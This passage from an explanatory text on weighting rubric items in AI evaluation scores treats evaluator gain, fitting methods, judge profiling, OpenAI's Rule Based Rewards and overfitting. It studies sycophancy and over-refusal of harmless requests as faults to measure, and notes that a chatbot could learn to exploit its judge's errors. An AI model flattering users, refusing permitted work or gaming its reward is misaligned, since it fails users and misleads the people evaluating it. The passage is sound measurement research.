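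A fault that 98% of replies lack cannot explain most of the differences between them, so C's small share of the variance is not in itself a mistake. But a correlation over all replies barely changes with the weight the score gives C. In 1,000 replies with these frequencies, about 20 contain C. If a reviewer reads the 13 replies with the highest weighted scores, all 13 contain C. With equal weights, three replies with all three faults come first and 157 tie for the next places, but only ten of those 157 contain C, so the reviewer's 13 would include about four with C. A coefficient of 4 on C would put all 20 above every other reply.

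Frequencies affect comparisons between models differently. A model's mean score is the sum of each coefficient times the frequency of its item, so even a rare item adds its full coefficient each time it occurs. Suppose a second model drops correct answers in 6% of replies instead of 2%, gives empty praise in 40% instead of 50%, and otherwise matches the first. The second model's mean weighted score is 1.18, and the first's is 1.16. With equal weights, the second scores 0.76 against 0.82 and looks less sycophantic, although it drops correct answers three times as often.

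### Rating error and gain

The evaluator's errors also change the effective weights. For a yes/no item, the *gain* is the evaluator's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. If an evaluator notices 60% of missing objections and wrongly reports a missing objection in 10% of the other replies, its gain on that item is 0.5. The item's average rating is then 0.5 higher, rather than 1 higher, for replies with the fault than for replies without it, so the item's effective weight is its coefficient times its gain.

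With gains of 0.9 for C, 0.5 for O and 0.8 for P, the coefficients 3, 2 and 1 become 2.7, 1.0 and 0.8. The researcher meant a missing objection to count twice as much as empty praise, but it now counts only slightly more. A reply with only C used to tie with a reply that had both O and P, but now scores 0.9 points higher on average.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, using model judges that give graded ratings. Their judges answer yes or no to whether a reply satisfies an item, and the rating is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a confident "yes" gives a high number. The gain is the difference in average rating between replies that satisfy the item and replies that do not. When Fan and colleagues reduced the ratings of one judge, Mistral-7B, to plain verdicts, the gains still varied, with a mean of 0.71 and a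 standard deviation of 0.37. Each gain came from a handful of replies to one prompt, so chance accounts for some of that spread.

In their main experiments the better of two replies is the one that satisfies more items. With K equally weighted items, they split the difference in score between replies i and j into three parts:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

B = Δ̄(nᵢ − nⱼ)/K

G = Σ(Δₖ − Δ̄)(Yᵢₖ − Yⱼₖ)/K

Here n is the number of items a reply satisfies, Δₖ is the gain of item k, Δ̄ is the average gain, and Y is 1 if the reply satisfies the item and 0 if not. B is the difference that equal gains would produce, G is the effect of unequal gains, and E collects the remaining rating errors. For example, suppose three items have gains of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and one reply satisfies the last two items while the other satisfies only the first. The reply that satisfies two items should win by B = 0.24, but G is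 −0.11, so unequal gains remove almost half of its lead before the errors in E are counted.

G can also be positive, when the better reply happens to satisfy the items with high gains. On PointRubric, a dataset with correct labels for every item, Mistral-7B's ratings ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when G was positive and 86.4% when it was negative.

Fan and colleagues made the rankings worse when they used the correct labels to rescale every item so that all the gains were equal. For Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the share of prompts whose replies all came out in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. For a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, on a second dataset, RubricHub-6, it fell from 37.0% to 22.0%. Rankings also got worse for the other two combinations of judge and dataset, while yes/no verdicts changed by less than a point either way.

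Rescaling fails because it divides an item's errors, as well as its signal, by the gain. If the evaluator can barely tell whether a reply satisfies an item, the gain is close to zero and the division inflates a score that is mostly noise. Measuring gains over thousands of replies would make them steadier but wouldn't solve this problem. A researcher who finds a gain of 0.5 on O should therefore try to improve the evaluator before doubling O's coefficient. Replacing Mistral-7B with Qwen3.6-27B, without changing the item weights, raised the share of correct rankings from 75.3% to 84.9% on PointRubric and from 14.9% to 37.0% on RubricHub-6.

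Fan and colleagues' remedy limits how much any item can contribute. For each prompt, their program divides all the ratings into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and pulls ratings outside those two medians back to the nearer one. This clipping improved the share of correct rankings by 0.5 to 5.1 points over the raw ratings. It made a larger difference in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with a method that rewards replies for scoring above others to the same prompt, and kept the items and the judge fixed. On WritingBench, where a different model did the scoring, Mistral-7B's score rose from 43.3 to 45.8 after training on raw ratings and to 52.2 with clipped ones.

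### Equal, official and learned weights

In their main experiments, Fan and colleagues used a reference ranking that counts satisfied items. This weights every item equally, so those experiments cannot show whether some items deserve more weight than others. They tested this separately on PointRubric, whose official weights are 3 for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones. The reference ranking in that test was the official total, which uses the same weights, so the official weights would have reproduced it exactly if the ratings were perfect.

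Despite this advantage, the official weights did no better overall than equal weights. The two were compared in ten cases, using two judges and five ways of transforming the ratings. The official weights ranked more prompts correctly in four cases, fewer in four and the same number in two. The published percentages imply about 520 prompts, and the number ranked correctly never differed by more than nine. Weights that a small network had learned from labelled examples beat equal weights in nine of the ten cases, by up to 5.2 points. The learned weights could adapt to the judge's errors as well as to the importance of the items, which may explain why they beat the official weights, which were correct by definition.

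This is good evidence that rating errors can outweigh a threefold difference in importance. It doesn't show whether a hard requirement should count three times as much as a soft one, because nobody outside the benchmark judged the replies as a whole.

*From Structure to Validity* compared four ways of combining the same item ratings. The simplest weights each item from 1 to 5 by importance and divides by the total weight. The second passes the weights down a tree of categories. The other two adjust the weights with a further formula, one in the flat list and the other in the tree. The simplest method picked the better reply in 73.2% of pairs with one judge and 73.0% with another. The other methods ranged from 1.67 percentage points worse to 0.27 points better.

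The experiment did not test equal weights, since even its simplest method uses weights from 1 to 5. It shows that elaborate weights add little to simple ones, but not whether simple weights improve on equal ones. Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting beat equal weights, so weighting may bring small gains. Both experiments averaged over ordinary pairs of replies, where weights are least likely to matter.

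### When the coefficients change the answer

If one reply has every fault of another and at least one more, any positive coefficients will rank the first as worse. Coefficients can only change the order when each reply has a fault that the other lacks. Three yes/no items give eight possible combinations and 28 pairs, and the coefficients don't affect the order in 19 of those pairs. With ten items, they don't affect it in only 11% of pairs.

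Dawes makes a related point about a dispute over ammunition for the Denver police. The parties could not agree on how to weight stopping power against the risk of injury, so two researchers weighted the two equally and found a bullet that everyone accepted. Dawes adds in a footnote that all but eight bullets were worse than some other bullet on both counts, and that any weighting would have picked one of those eight.

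Options that survive such a comparison tend to be better on one quality and worse on another, and the case for equal weights is weakest for options like these. In the formula for X + 2Y and 2X + Y, a correlation of −0.5 between X and Y lowers the correlation between the two sums to 0.50, and a correlation of −0.8 lowers it to zero. A researcher who scores replies for both caution and usefulness could find a similarly strong negative correlation if the most cautious replies are usually the least useful. Two reasonable sets of weights would then give unrelated rankings. *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions: There are No Free Lunches* analyses the losses from incorrect weights when attributes are negatively correlated.

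Rare, grave acts need a large coefficient to reach the top of a list ranked by score, as C's did above. But a large coefficient also multiplies the points from false alarms. Suppose the evaluator detects 95% of dropped answers and wrongly reports one in 5% of other replies (a gain of 0.9). In 1,000 replies, it will flag 19 of the 20 real cases and 49 false ones. Each false alarm adds as many points as a real case, so raising the coefficient from 3 to 10 lifts both groups equally. Having a second evaluator check the 68 flagged replies would help more.

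Duplicated items change the effective weights even when the coefficients stay the same. If the rubric had two items for empty praise, one about the user and one about the question, and they always occurred together, praise would in effect have a coefficient of 2. Its share of the variance would rise from 20% to 50%, and C's would fall from 14% to 9%. HealthBench's haemophilia rubric has such a pair, both about calling for help. Positive correlation between items makes the choice of weights less important for a fixed list, but the choice of which items to include still affects the scores.

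A cut-off can turn a tiny difference between coefficients into a large difference in results. Suppose a laboratory flags every reply that scores 3 or more. With coefficients of 3, 2 and 1 and the frequencies above, it flags 16.7% of replies, most of them because they have both O and P. Changing the coefficient on O to 1.9 would produce scores that correlate with the originals at 0.9997, but the replies with only O and P would score 2.9, so the laboratory would flag only the 2% that contain C.

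William Remus and a colleague raised a similar objection to Dawes and Corrigan in 1978, arguing that a correlation doesn't account for how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A university with a fixed number of places, for example, only needs a good ranking of its applicants. His reply answers the objection for someone choosing the least sycophantic of several models, but it is less helpful to someone who must decide whether a particular transcript is bad enough to report.

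A weighted sum can also be the wrong rule, although it can approximate some nonlinear rules well. In the ellipse experiment, the true value was a sum of products of size, eccentricity and greyness, yet an equally weighted sum correlated with it at 0.97. Dawes's explanation requires that a higher value on each item always shifts the true value in the same direction, whatever the other items are. An item for confident wording doesn't meet this condition, because confidence is a merit in a correct answer and a fault in a wrong one, so no single coefficient is right for both.

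In a sum, merits can also compensate for faults. If the HealthBench reply about the haemophilia patient had also given the dose of clotting factor, its score would have risen from −0.12 to (7 + 8 − 10)/25, or 0.20, even though it still never told the user to get help. A sum can rule this out only if the penalty exceeds the total points a reply could earn elsewhere, which in a long rubric may come from dozens of small merits.

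The alternative is a veto. In MBABench-2.0, for example, a workbook with incorrect final calculations cannot pass, however good it is otherwise. A veto makes the score depend heavily on the accuracy of one rating. If the evaluator wrongly reports a serious fault in 5% of sound replies, one veto item fails 5% of them, and five such items with independent errors fail about 23%.

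## Fitting coefficients to an evaluator's ratings

A researcher can estimate the coefficients from overall judgments of some replies. One evaluator rates the items, and the same evaluator or another judges each reply as a whole. A computer then searches for the coefficients that produce totals closest to the overall judgments. The search method depends on whether those judgments are numbers, choices between two replies, or rankings.

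### Least squares on overall ratings

If the evaluator gives each reply a number R, the usual method is least squares. It finds the constant w₀ and the coefficients w₁ to wₖ that make the sum of squared errors over all the rated replies as small as possible:

Σ(R − w₀ − w₁x₁ − … − wₖxₖ)²

The constant is the predicted rating of a reply with none of the faults.

A reader rated five replies for sycophancy, giving them 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9. A constant of 1 with coefficients of 6 for a dropped answer (C), 1 for a missing objection (O) and 1 for empty praise (P) reproduces these ratings exactly. By this reader's ratings, a dropped answer is six times as bad as a missing objection, compared with one and a half times under the researcher's coefficients of 3, 2 and 1.

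An exact fit is weak evidence when a constant and three coefficients are fitted to only five ratings. If the reader had given the last reply an 8, the best constant would be 1.25 and the best coefficients 5.5, 0.75 and 0.75, and these would miss four of the five ratings by a quarter of a point. Changing one rating by one point shifts all four numbers, so a useful fit needs many more replies.

Fitted coefficients also depend on how accurately the evaluator rates the items. Suppose 30% of replies leave out an objection, and the evaluator notices 60% of these and wrongly reports a missing objection in 10% of the others. Then 72% of the replies it flags have the fault, compared with 16% of the rest, so a flag raises the probability of the fault by 0.56. If the reader adds 2 points for a missing objection, and the items are unrelated, the fitted coefficient will be about 2 × 0.56, or 1.12.

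The evaluator's gain on this item is 0.5, so dividing by the gain would have raised the coefficient from 2 to 4. Least squares lowers the coefficient instead, because a flag from an inaccurate evaluator is weak evidence. This may partly explain why learned weights did better than the official ones on PointRubric.

### Logistic regression on pairwise choices

Many people find it easier to say which of two replies is worse than to give either one a number. Logistic regression uses such choices. It models the probability that the evaluator calls reply A more sycophantic than reply B:

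P(A) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

z = b + w₁(x₁ᴬ − x₁ᴮ) + … + wₖ(xₖᴬ − xₖᴮ)

The constant b accounts for any tendency the evaluator has to choose whichever reply comes first. The program adjusts b and the coefficients to make the evaluator's actual choices as probable as possible.

Since z is the natural logarithm of the odds, a simple case can be worked out by hand. Suppose a reader with no such habit (b = 0) judges 100 pairs of each kind below.

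| Reply A has | Reply B has | Reader calls A worse | Log odds | What this fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | no fault | 70 times | 0.847 | P |
| O | P | 60 times | 0.405 | O − P |
| C | O and P | 80 times | 1.386 | C − O − P |

The coefficients are therefore 0.85 for P, 1.25 for O and 3.49 for C. The third comparison determines how C ranks against the other two faults together. The researcher, who set the weights by comparing single items, did not make this comparison.

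The size of the coefficients now matters as well as their ratios. Multiplying them all by ten would leave the order of the replies unchanged, but the model would predict that the reader almost always picks C over O and P. The reader actually did so 80 times in 100. If the reader had picked C all 100 times, the best-fitting coefficient would be infinite.

### Hinge loss and a penalty on size

An evaluator who ranks several replies provides an order for each pair. If reply a should score higher than reply b, the hinge loss for that pair is

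max(0, 1 + S_b − S_a)

The loss is zero when a leads by at least one point, and otherwise equals the number of points by which a falls short of that lead. Suppose the reader ranks a reply with C as more sycophantic than a reply with O and P. With coefficients of 3, 2 and 1, both replies score 3 and the loss is 1. Raising C's coefficient to 3.5 halves the loss, and raising it to 4 removes it. Raising it further doesn't improve the fit for this pair, whereas in logistic regression a bigger lead always fits a unanimous choice slightly better.

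The required lead of one point means little by itself, because multiplying every coefficient by ten turns a lead of 0.1 into a lead of 1. Researchers therefore often add a penalty, λ(w₁² + … + wₖ²), to the loss. A coefficient then grows only if the better fit lowers the loss by more than the penalty raises it. The researcher chooses λ, where zero removes the penalty and very high values push every coefficient close to zero.

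The penalty also helps with duplicate items. Suppose a rubric has two items for empty praise that always occur together, and the reader adds 1 point for the pair. Coefficients of 5 and −4 fit the ratings as well as 0.5 and 0.5 do. The squares add up to 41 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the penalty favours 0.5 and 0.5. A common version in machine learning, called weight decay, pulls every coefficient slightly towards zero at each fitting step.

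### A model of the evaluator

All of these methods produce a model of the evaluator. The coefficients show how one evaluator's overall judgments vary with the item ratings, and psychologists in the 1960s called such a set of weights the judge's "policy". A policy can be wrong, but the model can also be more accurate than the evaluator it describes.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed this with 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how psychotic 861 psychiatric patients were, using only the patients' scores on 11 scales of a personality test. Goldberg fitted 11 coefficients to each clinician's ratings by least squares, without using the patients' diagnoses. The typical clinician's ratings correlated with the actual diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical model's predictions at 0.31 (the first row of Dawes's comparison). The model was more accurate than the clinician it was fitted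 to in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg fitted the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

Goldberg explains the result with an equation for the correlation between a clinician's ratings and the diagnoses. With the symbols renamed, it is

clinician = M × D × J + N × √(1 − D²) × √(1 − J²)

model = M × D

D is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best weighted sum of the 11 scores, here 0.46. J is the correlation between a clinician's ratings and the weighted sum that models them, on average 0.77. M is the correlation between those two weighted sums, on average 0.68, and measures how close the clinician's weights are to the best ones. N, on average 0.08, represents valid insight that a weighted sum cannot express.

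For the typical clinician, the first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the second is 0.05. The model is perfectly consistent, so J becomes 1, which raises the first term to 0.31 and removes the second. The model does better because the clinicians lost more through inconsistency (0.07) than they gained from subtler reasoning (0.05).

The model's advantage disappears when something else, such as averaging across raters, has already removed the inconsistency. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a model of that average correlated at 0.33. A researcher who can have several readers rate every reply should therefore average their ratings, while one with a single erratic reader may do better with a model of that reader's ratings.

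Later studies found gains of a similar size. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from medical diagnosis to weather forecasting. Models beat the people they described in 42 tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices, although Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that expertise explains the difference. For the pathologists in the Hodgkin's disease study that Dawes cites, the change was −0.01. Their overall ratings did not predict survival, so the ratings held little predictive information for a model to recover.

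### Bias that the fit preserves

Fitting a model sets J to 1 but leaves M unchanged. Even a model of the average judgment of all 29 clinicians reached only 0.33, compared with 0.46 for the best weights. By Dawes's figures, equal weights reached 0.34 on the same patients, so the clinicians' shared ideas about which scores mattered most did not help. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and a colleague that the model will reproduce any misconceptions the judges share.

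The sycophancy score could inherit a bias in the same way. Suppose a reader's ratings vary at random by about 2 points from reply to reply. With 400 replies, half of them containing empty praise, P's coefficient will have a standard error of only about 0.2. Now suppose the reader also dislikes an informal tone and adds 2 points whenever a reply has one. No item covers tone, but 80% of replies with empty praise are informal, compared with 30% of the others. Least squares will therefore add 2 × (0.8 − 0.3), or 1 point, to P's coefficient. More ratings from this reader will reduce the random error but won't remove this bias.

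Using several evaluators helps only if their biases differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a cheaper automated judge. Three language models gave the same wrong answer as that judge in 242 of 252 verdicts, and their median did so in 82 of the 84 cases. Coefficients fitted to that median would reproduce nearly all of these errors if the items could represent them.

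### Fitting to individual people

People also disagree, so one set of coefficients may describe none of them well. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) tried to predict each person's ratings separately. They generated 250 conversations in which an AI system helps a simulated user with Microsoft's Azure software. Three of 24 professional annotators read each conversation and answered nine questions on topics such as conciseness, citations and overall user satisfaction, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

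GPT-3.5 answered the same nine questions, and a small neural network learned to predict a particular annotator's response from GPT-3.5's probabilities for each answer. The network has some parameters shared across annotators and some specific to each one. It is still a model of the evaluators, as a fitted weighted sum would be, but it is more flexible and so has no list of coefficients to inspect.

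The network's predictions of overall satisfaction correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.40 on conversations left out of training, compared with 0.18 for GPT-3.5's own satisfaction ratings. On 223 conversations with real users, the correlations were 0.35 for the network and 0.14 for GPT-3.5. Without the parameters for individual annotators, the network's correlation on the real conversations fell to 0.20.

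Hashemi and colleagues also report a typical error of 0.396 points on the generated conversations, compared with 0.82 for always guessing the average rating, and conclude that the network explains about three-quarters of the variance. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.40. If both figures describe the same pooled ratings, the network can explain at most 16% of the variance, and its error must be at least 0.75. The correlation gives the more cautious estimate of how well the method works.

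In another experiment, they gave the network the annotators' answers to the eight specific questions as well as GPT-3.5's, and the correlation on the real conversations rose from 0.35 to 0.72. Better answers to these questions would therefore have improved the predictions more than a better way of combining GPT-3.5's answers could.

### JudgeProfile

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, applied logistic regression to language-model judges on a much larger scale. They gathered 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public datasets and asked 21 language models which reply in each pair was better. They also asked each model which reply had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. They asked every attribute question twice, swapping the order of the replies, which took 182.7 million requests.

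Each judge had its own set of 87 coefficients, fitted to its overall choices. The fitted models predicted about 82% of those choices. Each judge's coefficients were stable across separate halves of the data, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99, but coefficients from different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average. For example, Gemma-3-27B's choices depended more on empathy than on correctness.

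Cao and colleagues argue that the judges mostly perceive the same things but prioritize them differently. Two judges that preferred different replies still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. That figure is somewhat inflated, because it excludes two judges with a strong position bias and counts a comparison only if each judge gave the same answer in both orders. Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that mattered most. When two judges preferred different replies, they agreed on which had the more correct final answer in 66.0% of cases and on which was more factually accurate in 64.2%. Some of their disagreements must therefore come from the item ratings.

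In a second experiment, Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute ratings but fitted new coefficients to the datasets' reference labels. They used 75% of the pairs for fitting and tested the result on the rest. Agreement with the labels rose for every judge, from an average of 66.48% for the judges' original choices to 71.97% with the new coefficients.

Much of the gain comes from one dataset, RM-Bench. Without it, the average improvement falls from 5.5 to 4.0 percentage points, which implies a gain of almost 30 points on RM-Bench if every dataset counts equally. Its pairs differ clearly in style, so the coefficients could predict the labels from style. A large gain on such a benchmark may reflect how its makers built the pairs more than what makes a reply good.

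The method needs few labels. With 256 labels per dataset, it beat fine-tuning (further training of the judge itself) for all four judges that Cao and colleagues compared. With 32 labels, two of the judges did slightly worse than before. With all the training labels, fine-tuning was better for three of the four. Most of the attributes added little. Six attributes per dataset, chosen for their large coefficients in the full fit, gave results within 1.4 points of those from all 87 for each judge.

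Coefficients fitted to reference labels model the source of those labels. The preferred reply tends to be the wordier one in Nectar, where the labels are an AI model's preferences, but the less wordy one in PPE Best-of-K, where they come from a benchmark. The two datasets would pull a wordiness coefficient in opposite directions, and a researcher would still have to decide which to follow.

### Rule Based Rewards

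OpenAI used fitted coefficients to train a chatbot, so errors in the score could change how the chatbot behaved. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests briefly and politely without refusing harmless ones. Human rankings had proved unreliable. For example, some annotators favoured replies to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere, and coefficients fitted to their rankings would have rewarded replies for including it.

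Mu and colleagues instead wrote yes/no statements about a reply, such as that it contains a short apology or criticises the user's morals. A model judge estimates the probability that each statement is true. Rules define five classes of reply: ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. They calculate the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant statements, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

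The probabilities of the statements and of the five classes together form the items. There are 20 for requests that the chatbot should refuse outright (hard refusals), 23 for requests it should decline with sympathy (soft refusals), and 18 for requests it should answer. The total reward for a reply is

R = R_help + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ

R_help comes from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score how helpful a reply is. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies receive higher total rewards.

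The only new human labels were for 518 replies, for which the researchers marked each statement true or false. They used these labels to improve the judge's prompts by hand. To fit the coefficients, they had a language model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For example, the replies for a hard refusal were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with disallowed content. The rules rank the ideal refusal first, the two flawed ones joint second and the disallowed reply last, which gives five ordered pairs. The program minimised the hinge loss over all such pairs, with weight decay.

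The hinge loss uses the total reward, so the coefficients also have to outweigh any reward model score that favours the worse reply. Suppose the reward model gives a polite refusal 0.5 and a reply with dangerous instructions 2.0, because the user asked for the instructions. The loss for that pair reaches zero only if the weighted sum gives the refusal at least 2.5 points more than the instructions. Fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of response were enough for a low error rate.

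### Fitted and hand-set coefficients compared

Mu and colleagues also set coefficients by hand for the five classes: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable with flaws, −1/3 for unacceptable, −1/3 for illogical and −1 for disallowed. They trained one chatbot with these coefficients and another with all of them multiplied by ten. The table gives the results in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two measures before it, 2ab/(a + b), so a chatbot scores well only if it avoids unsafe content and answers harmless requests.

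| Coefficients | No unsafe content | No over-refusal | F1 | Ideal style in hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 76.7 |
| Hand-set | 96.2 | 90.3 | 93.1 | 2.9 |
| Hand-set, times ten | 98.6 | 87.7 | 92.9 | 67.5 |

The F1 scores have standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9 points, so the fitted coefficients' lead of about one point could be due to chance. The fitted version refused fewer harmless requests but produced more unsafe content. Mu and colleagues also list a third hand-set version without explaining its coefficients. It scored highest on refusal style (86.3%) and lowest on F1 (89.5%).

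The difference in style between the first two hand-set versions is more informative. Their coefficients have the same ratios, so on their own they would rank any set of replies identically. But the program adds the weighted sum to the reward model's score, so the size of the coefficients also matters. In the example above, coefficients of 1 and −1 give the refusal a lead of 2 points in the weighted sum but only 0.5 in the total reward, while the larger coefficients give it a lead of 18.5 in the total reward. Fitting with the hinge loss adjusts this size automatically, which is an advantage over choosing it by trial and error.

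The paper's own table of these results appears to have its two safety headings reversed, so the table above swaps them, which doesn't affect F1. As printed, the chatbot trained on human safety data avoided over-refusal 99.3% of the time and unsafe content only 75.3% of the time, but the text describes it as very safe and too ready to refuse. The text also says that the version with coefficients multiplied by ten was about as safe as that chatbot and refused much less, which fits only the swapped headings. But for the rows on a chatbot trained on outdated safety data, the text matches the headings as printed.

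Yang and colleagues have since also trained models on item ratings with ICW, and Fan and colleagues did so with clipped ratings, but neither group fitted its weights to rankings in this way.

### Auditing the evidence

The fitted rewards ranked replies almost exactly as intended. With the largest model judge, an inferior reply outscored the ideal one in 0.28% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.51% for soft refusals and 1.52% for requests that the chatbot should answer. These figures come from prompts left out of the fitting, but they are weak evidence that the score identifies good replies.

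One reason is that the target rankings came from the researchers' own rules. A low error rate shows that the coefficients reproduce those rules, and nobody outside the project ranked the replies. The task was also easy, because the rules rank the five classes and the probabilities of those classes are among the items. A large positive coefficient on "ideal" and a large negative one on "disallowed" are enough to reproduce most of the target ranking. This may explain why the simple hand-set coefficients came so close on F1.

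The same model judge had also filtered the synthetic replies. If a reply did not seem to have the intended traits, the program generated another. Suppose the judge recognises 90 of 100 judgmental refusals. The filter replaces the other 10 with refusals that the judge recognises, so the judge's detection rate on the final data looks like 100%. The chatbot's real replies are not filtered this way during training.

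Mu and colleagues checked the judge against their hand labels and report an average accuracy of 93.6%, but they had tuned the judge's prompts on the same 518 replies. They also chose the strongest weight decay that did not raise the error rate on the test set, so the test prompts were not strictly held out. Tuning a single setting leaves little room for overfitting, and this is a smaller problem than the filter.

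Mu and colleagues evaluated the finished chatbots automatically, using new prompts and no fitted coefficients. But the evaluation still relied on the model judge's ratings of the same statements, so a chatbot that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes could score well. They acknowledge that the errors may be correlated, and they also used other evaluators.

One of these was Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, it rated 95.2% of replies as safe for the chatbot trained with fitted coefficients, compared with 85.7% for a chatbot trained only to be helpful. The researchers' own measure, which was based on the training items, gave 96.0% and 69.3%. The improvement was therefore 9.5 points by Llama Guard and 26.7 points by the researchers' measure, though some of that gap may reflect different definitions of unsafe content rather than error.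 OpenAI's moderation model showed an improvement of 22.2 points, but the researchers had also used it to select the prompts and help filter the synthetic replies, so its result is less independent than Llama Guard's.

Human evaluators then compared three large chatbots on 283 requests that should be answered and 70 that should get a hard refusal. F1 was 97.1% for the chatbot trained with the fitted coefficients, 91.7% for one trained on human safety data and 95.8% for one trained only to be helpful. The lead over the human-data chatbot is well beyond the standard errors, but the lead over the helpful-only one is just 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

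The evaluators did not see the chatbots' names, and the replies appeared in random order. However, the evaluators were researchers on the team who knew the policy well, so they were unlikely to object to it. They might also have recognised their own chatbot. In the two hard refusals that Mu and colleagues print, the team's chatbot begins with "My apologies", while the human-data chatbot begins with "Sorry".

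No human evaluator compared fitted with hand-set coefficients. The hand-set versions were smaller chatbots, which Mu and colleagues assessed only with the automated measure. The one-point difference in F1 therefore depends entirely on a judge that also supplied the training reward.

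## Overfitting and held-out validation

In 1950 the psychologist Edward Cureton published *Validity, Reliability and Baloney*, a short paper about a test that could not predict grades. He had the grades of 29 students. For each student, he threw 85 numbered tags on a table and noted which landed with the number facing up. He treated each tag as a test item and made a scoring key from the tags whose landings happened to correlate with the grades. When he scored the same 29 students with this key, their scores correlated with their grades at 0.82. Cureton thought "baloney" was the only sound interpretation of a validity figure calculated from the same data used to make the key.

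He got such a high figure because he had many tags and few students. With 29 students, the correlation between a worthless tag and the grades has a standard deviation of about 0.19. Suppose someone keeps the 25 tags with the largest correlations, positive or negative, and scores each according to the sign of its correlation. Each tag will then correlate with the grades at about 0.30, and their sum will correlate at about 0.84.

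### How much a fit explains by chance

Cureton's key amounts to giving each tag a coefficient of 1, −1 or 0. Least squares can choose any number, so it fits accidents more closely. If k items have no relation to n ratings, least squares still explains, on average, this share of the variance in those ratings:

k/(n − 1)

Fitting k items that are unrelated to the ratings of n transcripts will still explain, on average, k/(n − 1) of the variance in those ratings. Subtracting the average rating leaves n − 1 independent ways for the ratings to vary, and each item lets the fit match one of them. With 20 items and 50 transcripts, the share explained is 20/49, or 41%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64. With three items and five ratings, as in the example where coefficients of 6, 1 and 1 matched the reader's ratings exactly, the share is 75%. With 20 items and 400 transcripts, the upper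 end of Dawes's rule of 15 or 20 cases per predictor, it falls to 5%.

On new transcripts, such coefficients predict ratings less accurately than using no score at all. If the 20 useless items are roughly normally distributed, the average squared error of the fitted predictions is about 1.75 times the variance of the ratings. Always guessing the average of the 50 original ratings gives an error of 1.02 times the variance.

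Psychologists knew about the problem long before Cureton's tags. In *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature*, de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues (2019) quote a warning from Selmer Larson in 1931 that a fitted correlation is likely to be "deceptively large". Larson and others devised correction formulas, but these rest on assumptions that are often hard to satisfy. Charles Mosier argued in 1951 that researchers must test fitted weights on a separate sample.

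Setting cases aside for testing leaves fewer for fitting, so Mosier proposed splitting the sample in half, fitting coefficients on each half and testing them on the other. De Rooij and colleagues regard this as the first *k-fold cross-validation*, with two folds. Researchers now more often use five or ten. With five, the program fits the coefficients on four-fifths of the transcripts, predicts the ratings of the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth, so that it never predicts a rating from coefficients fitted to that rating.

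Cross-validation exposes chance fit because a chance pattern in one part of the data is not expected to recur in another. A key built from half of Cureton's students would have, on average, about zero correlation with the grades of the other half. But cross-validation must repeat every step that used the ratings, on the training portion alone. If Cureton had chosen his tags using all 29 students and then cross-validated only their weights, the result would still have looked impressive, because the choice of tags had already used the test students' grades.

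### Penalties and equal weights

An equal-weights score is much harder to overfit. If a researcher fixes the directions of 20 useless items in advance, adds them up and fits only the slope of the total, the total is expected to explain 1/49, or about 2%, of the variance in 50 ratings. Cureton recommended equal weights for standardised scores in 1951, arguing that they would probably do better than fitted weights in a second sample. In 1959, Lawshe and a colleague compared four weighting schemes, including simple addition and least squares. De Rooij and colleagues report that none of the four did better than the others.

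Penalizing the size of the coefficients is a compromise between equal weights and an unrestricted fit. Halving every fitted coefficient in the example above would reduce the error on new transcripts from 1.75 to 1.20 times the variance, because the error that useless coefficients add depends on their squares. Halving the coefficients would also halve the contribution of any useful items, so the right amount of shrinkage depends on how informative the items are.

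For a single item, Richard Darlington worked out the best amount in 1978. If the item correlates with the ratings at r in the long run, the fitted coefficient predicts best after multiplication by

s = 1 / [1 + (1 − r²) / (r²(n − 3))]

For an item with a true correlation of 0.3, the fitted coefficient predicts best when multiplied by a factor s, which is 0.82 with 50 transcripts and 0.63 with 20. Because s is always below 1, the unadjusted coefficient is never the best one for prediction. Researchers don't know the true correlation, so in practice they choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation.

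Standard penalties pull the coefficients towards zero. For a rubric whose items all describe faults, it may make more sense to pull them towards each other, so that the items get equal weights unless the data are strong enough to support different ones. De Rooij and colleagues show that ordinary software can do this if the total score is added as an extra predictor and only departures from equal weights are penalised. This reduced the prediction error in their one example, which predicted psychological symptoms from nine subscales of a questionnaire.

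### Fitting by hand

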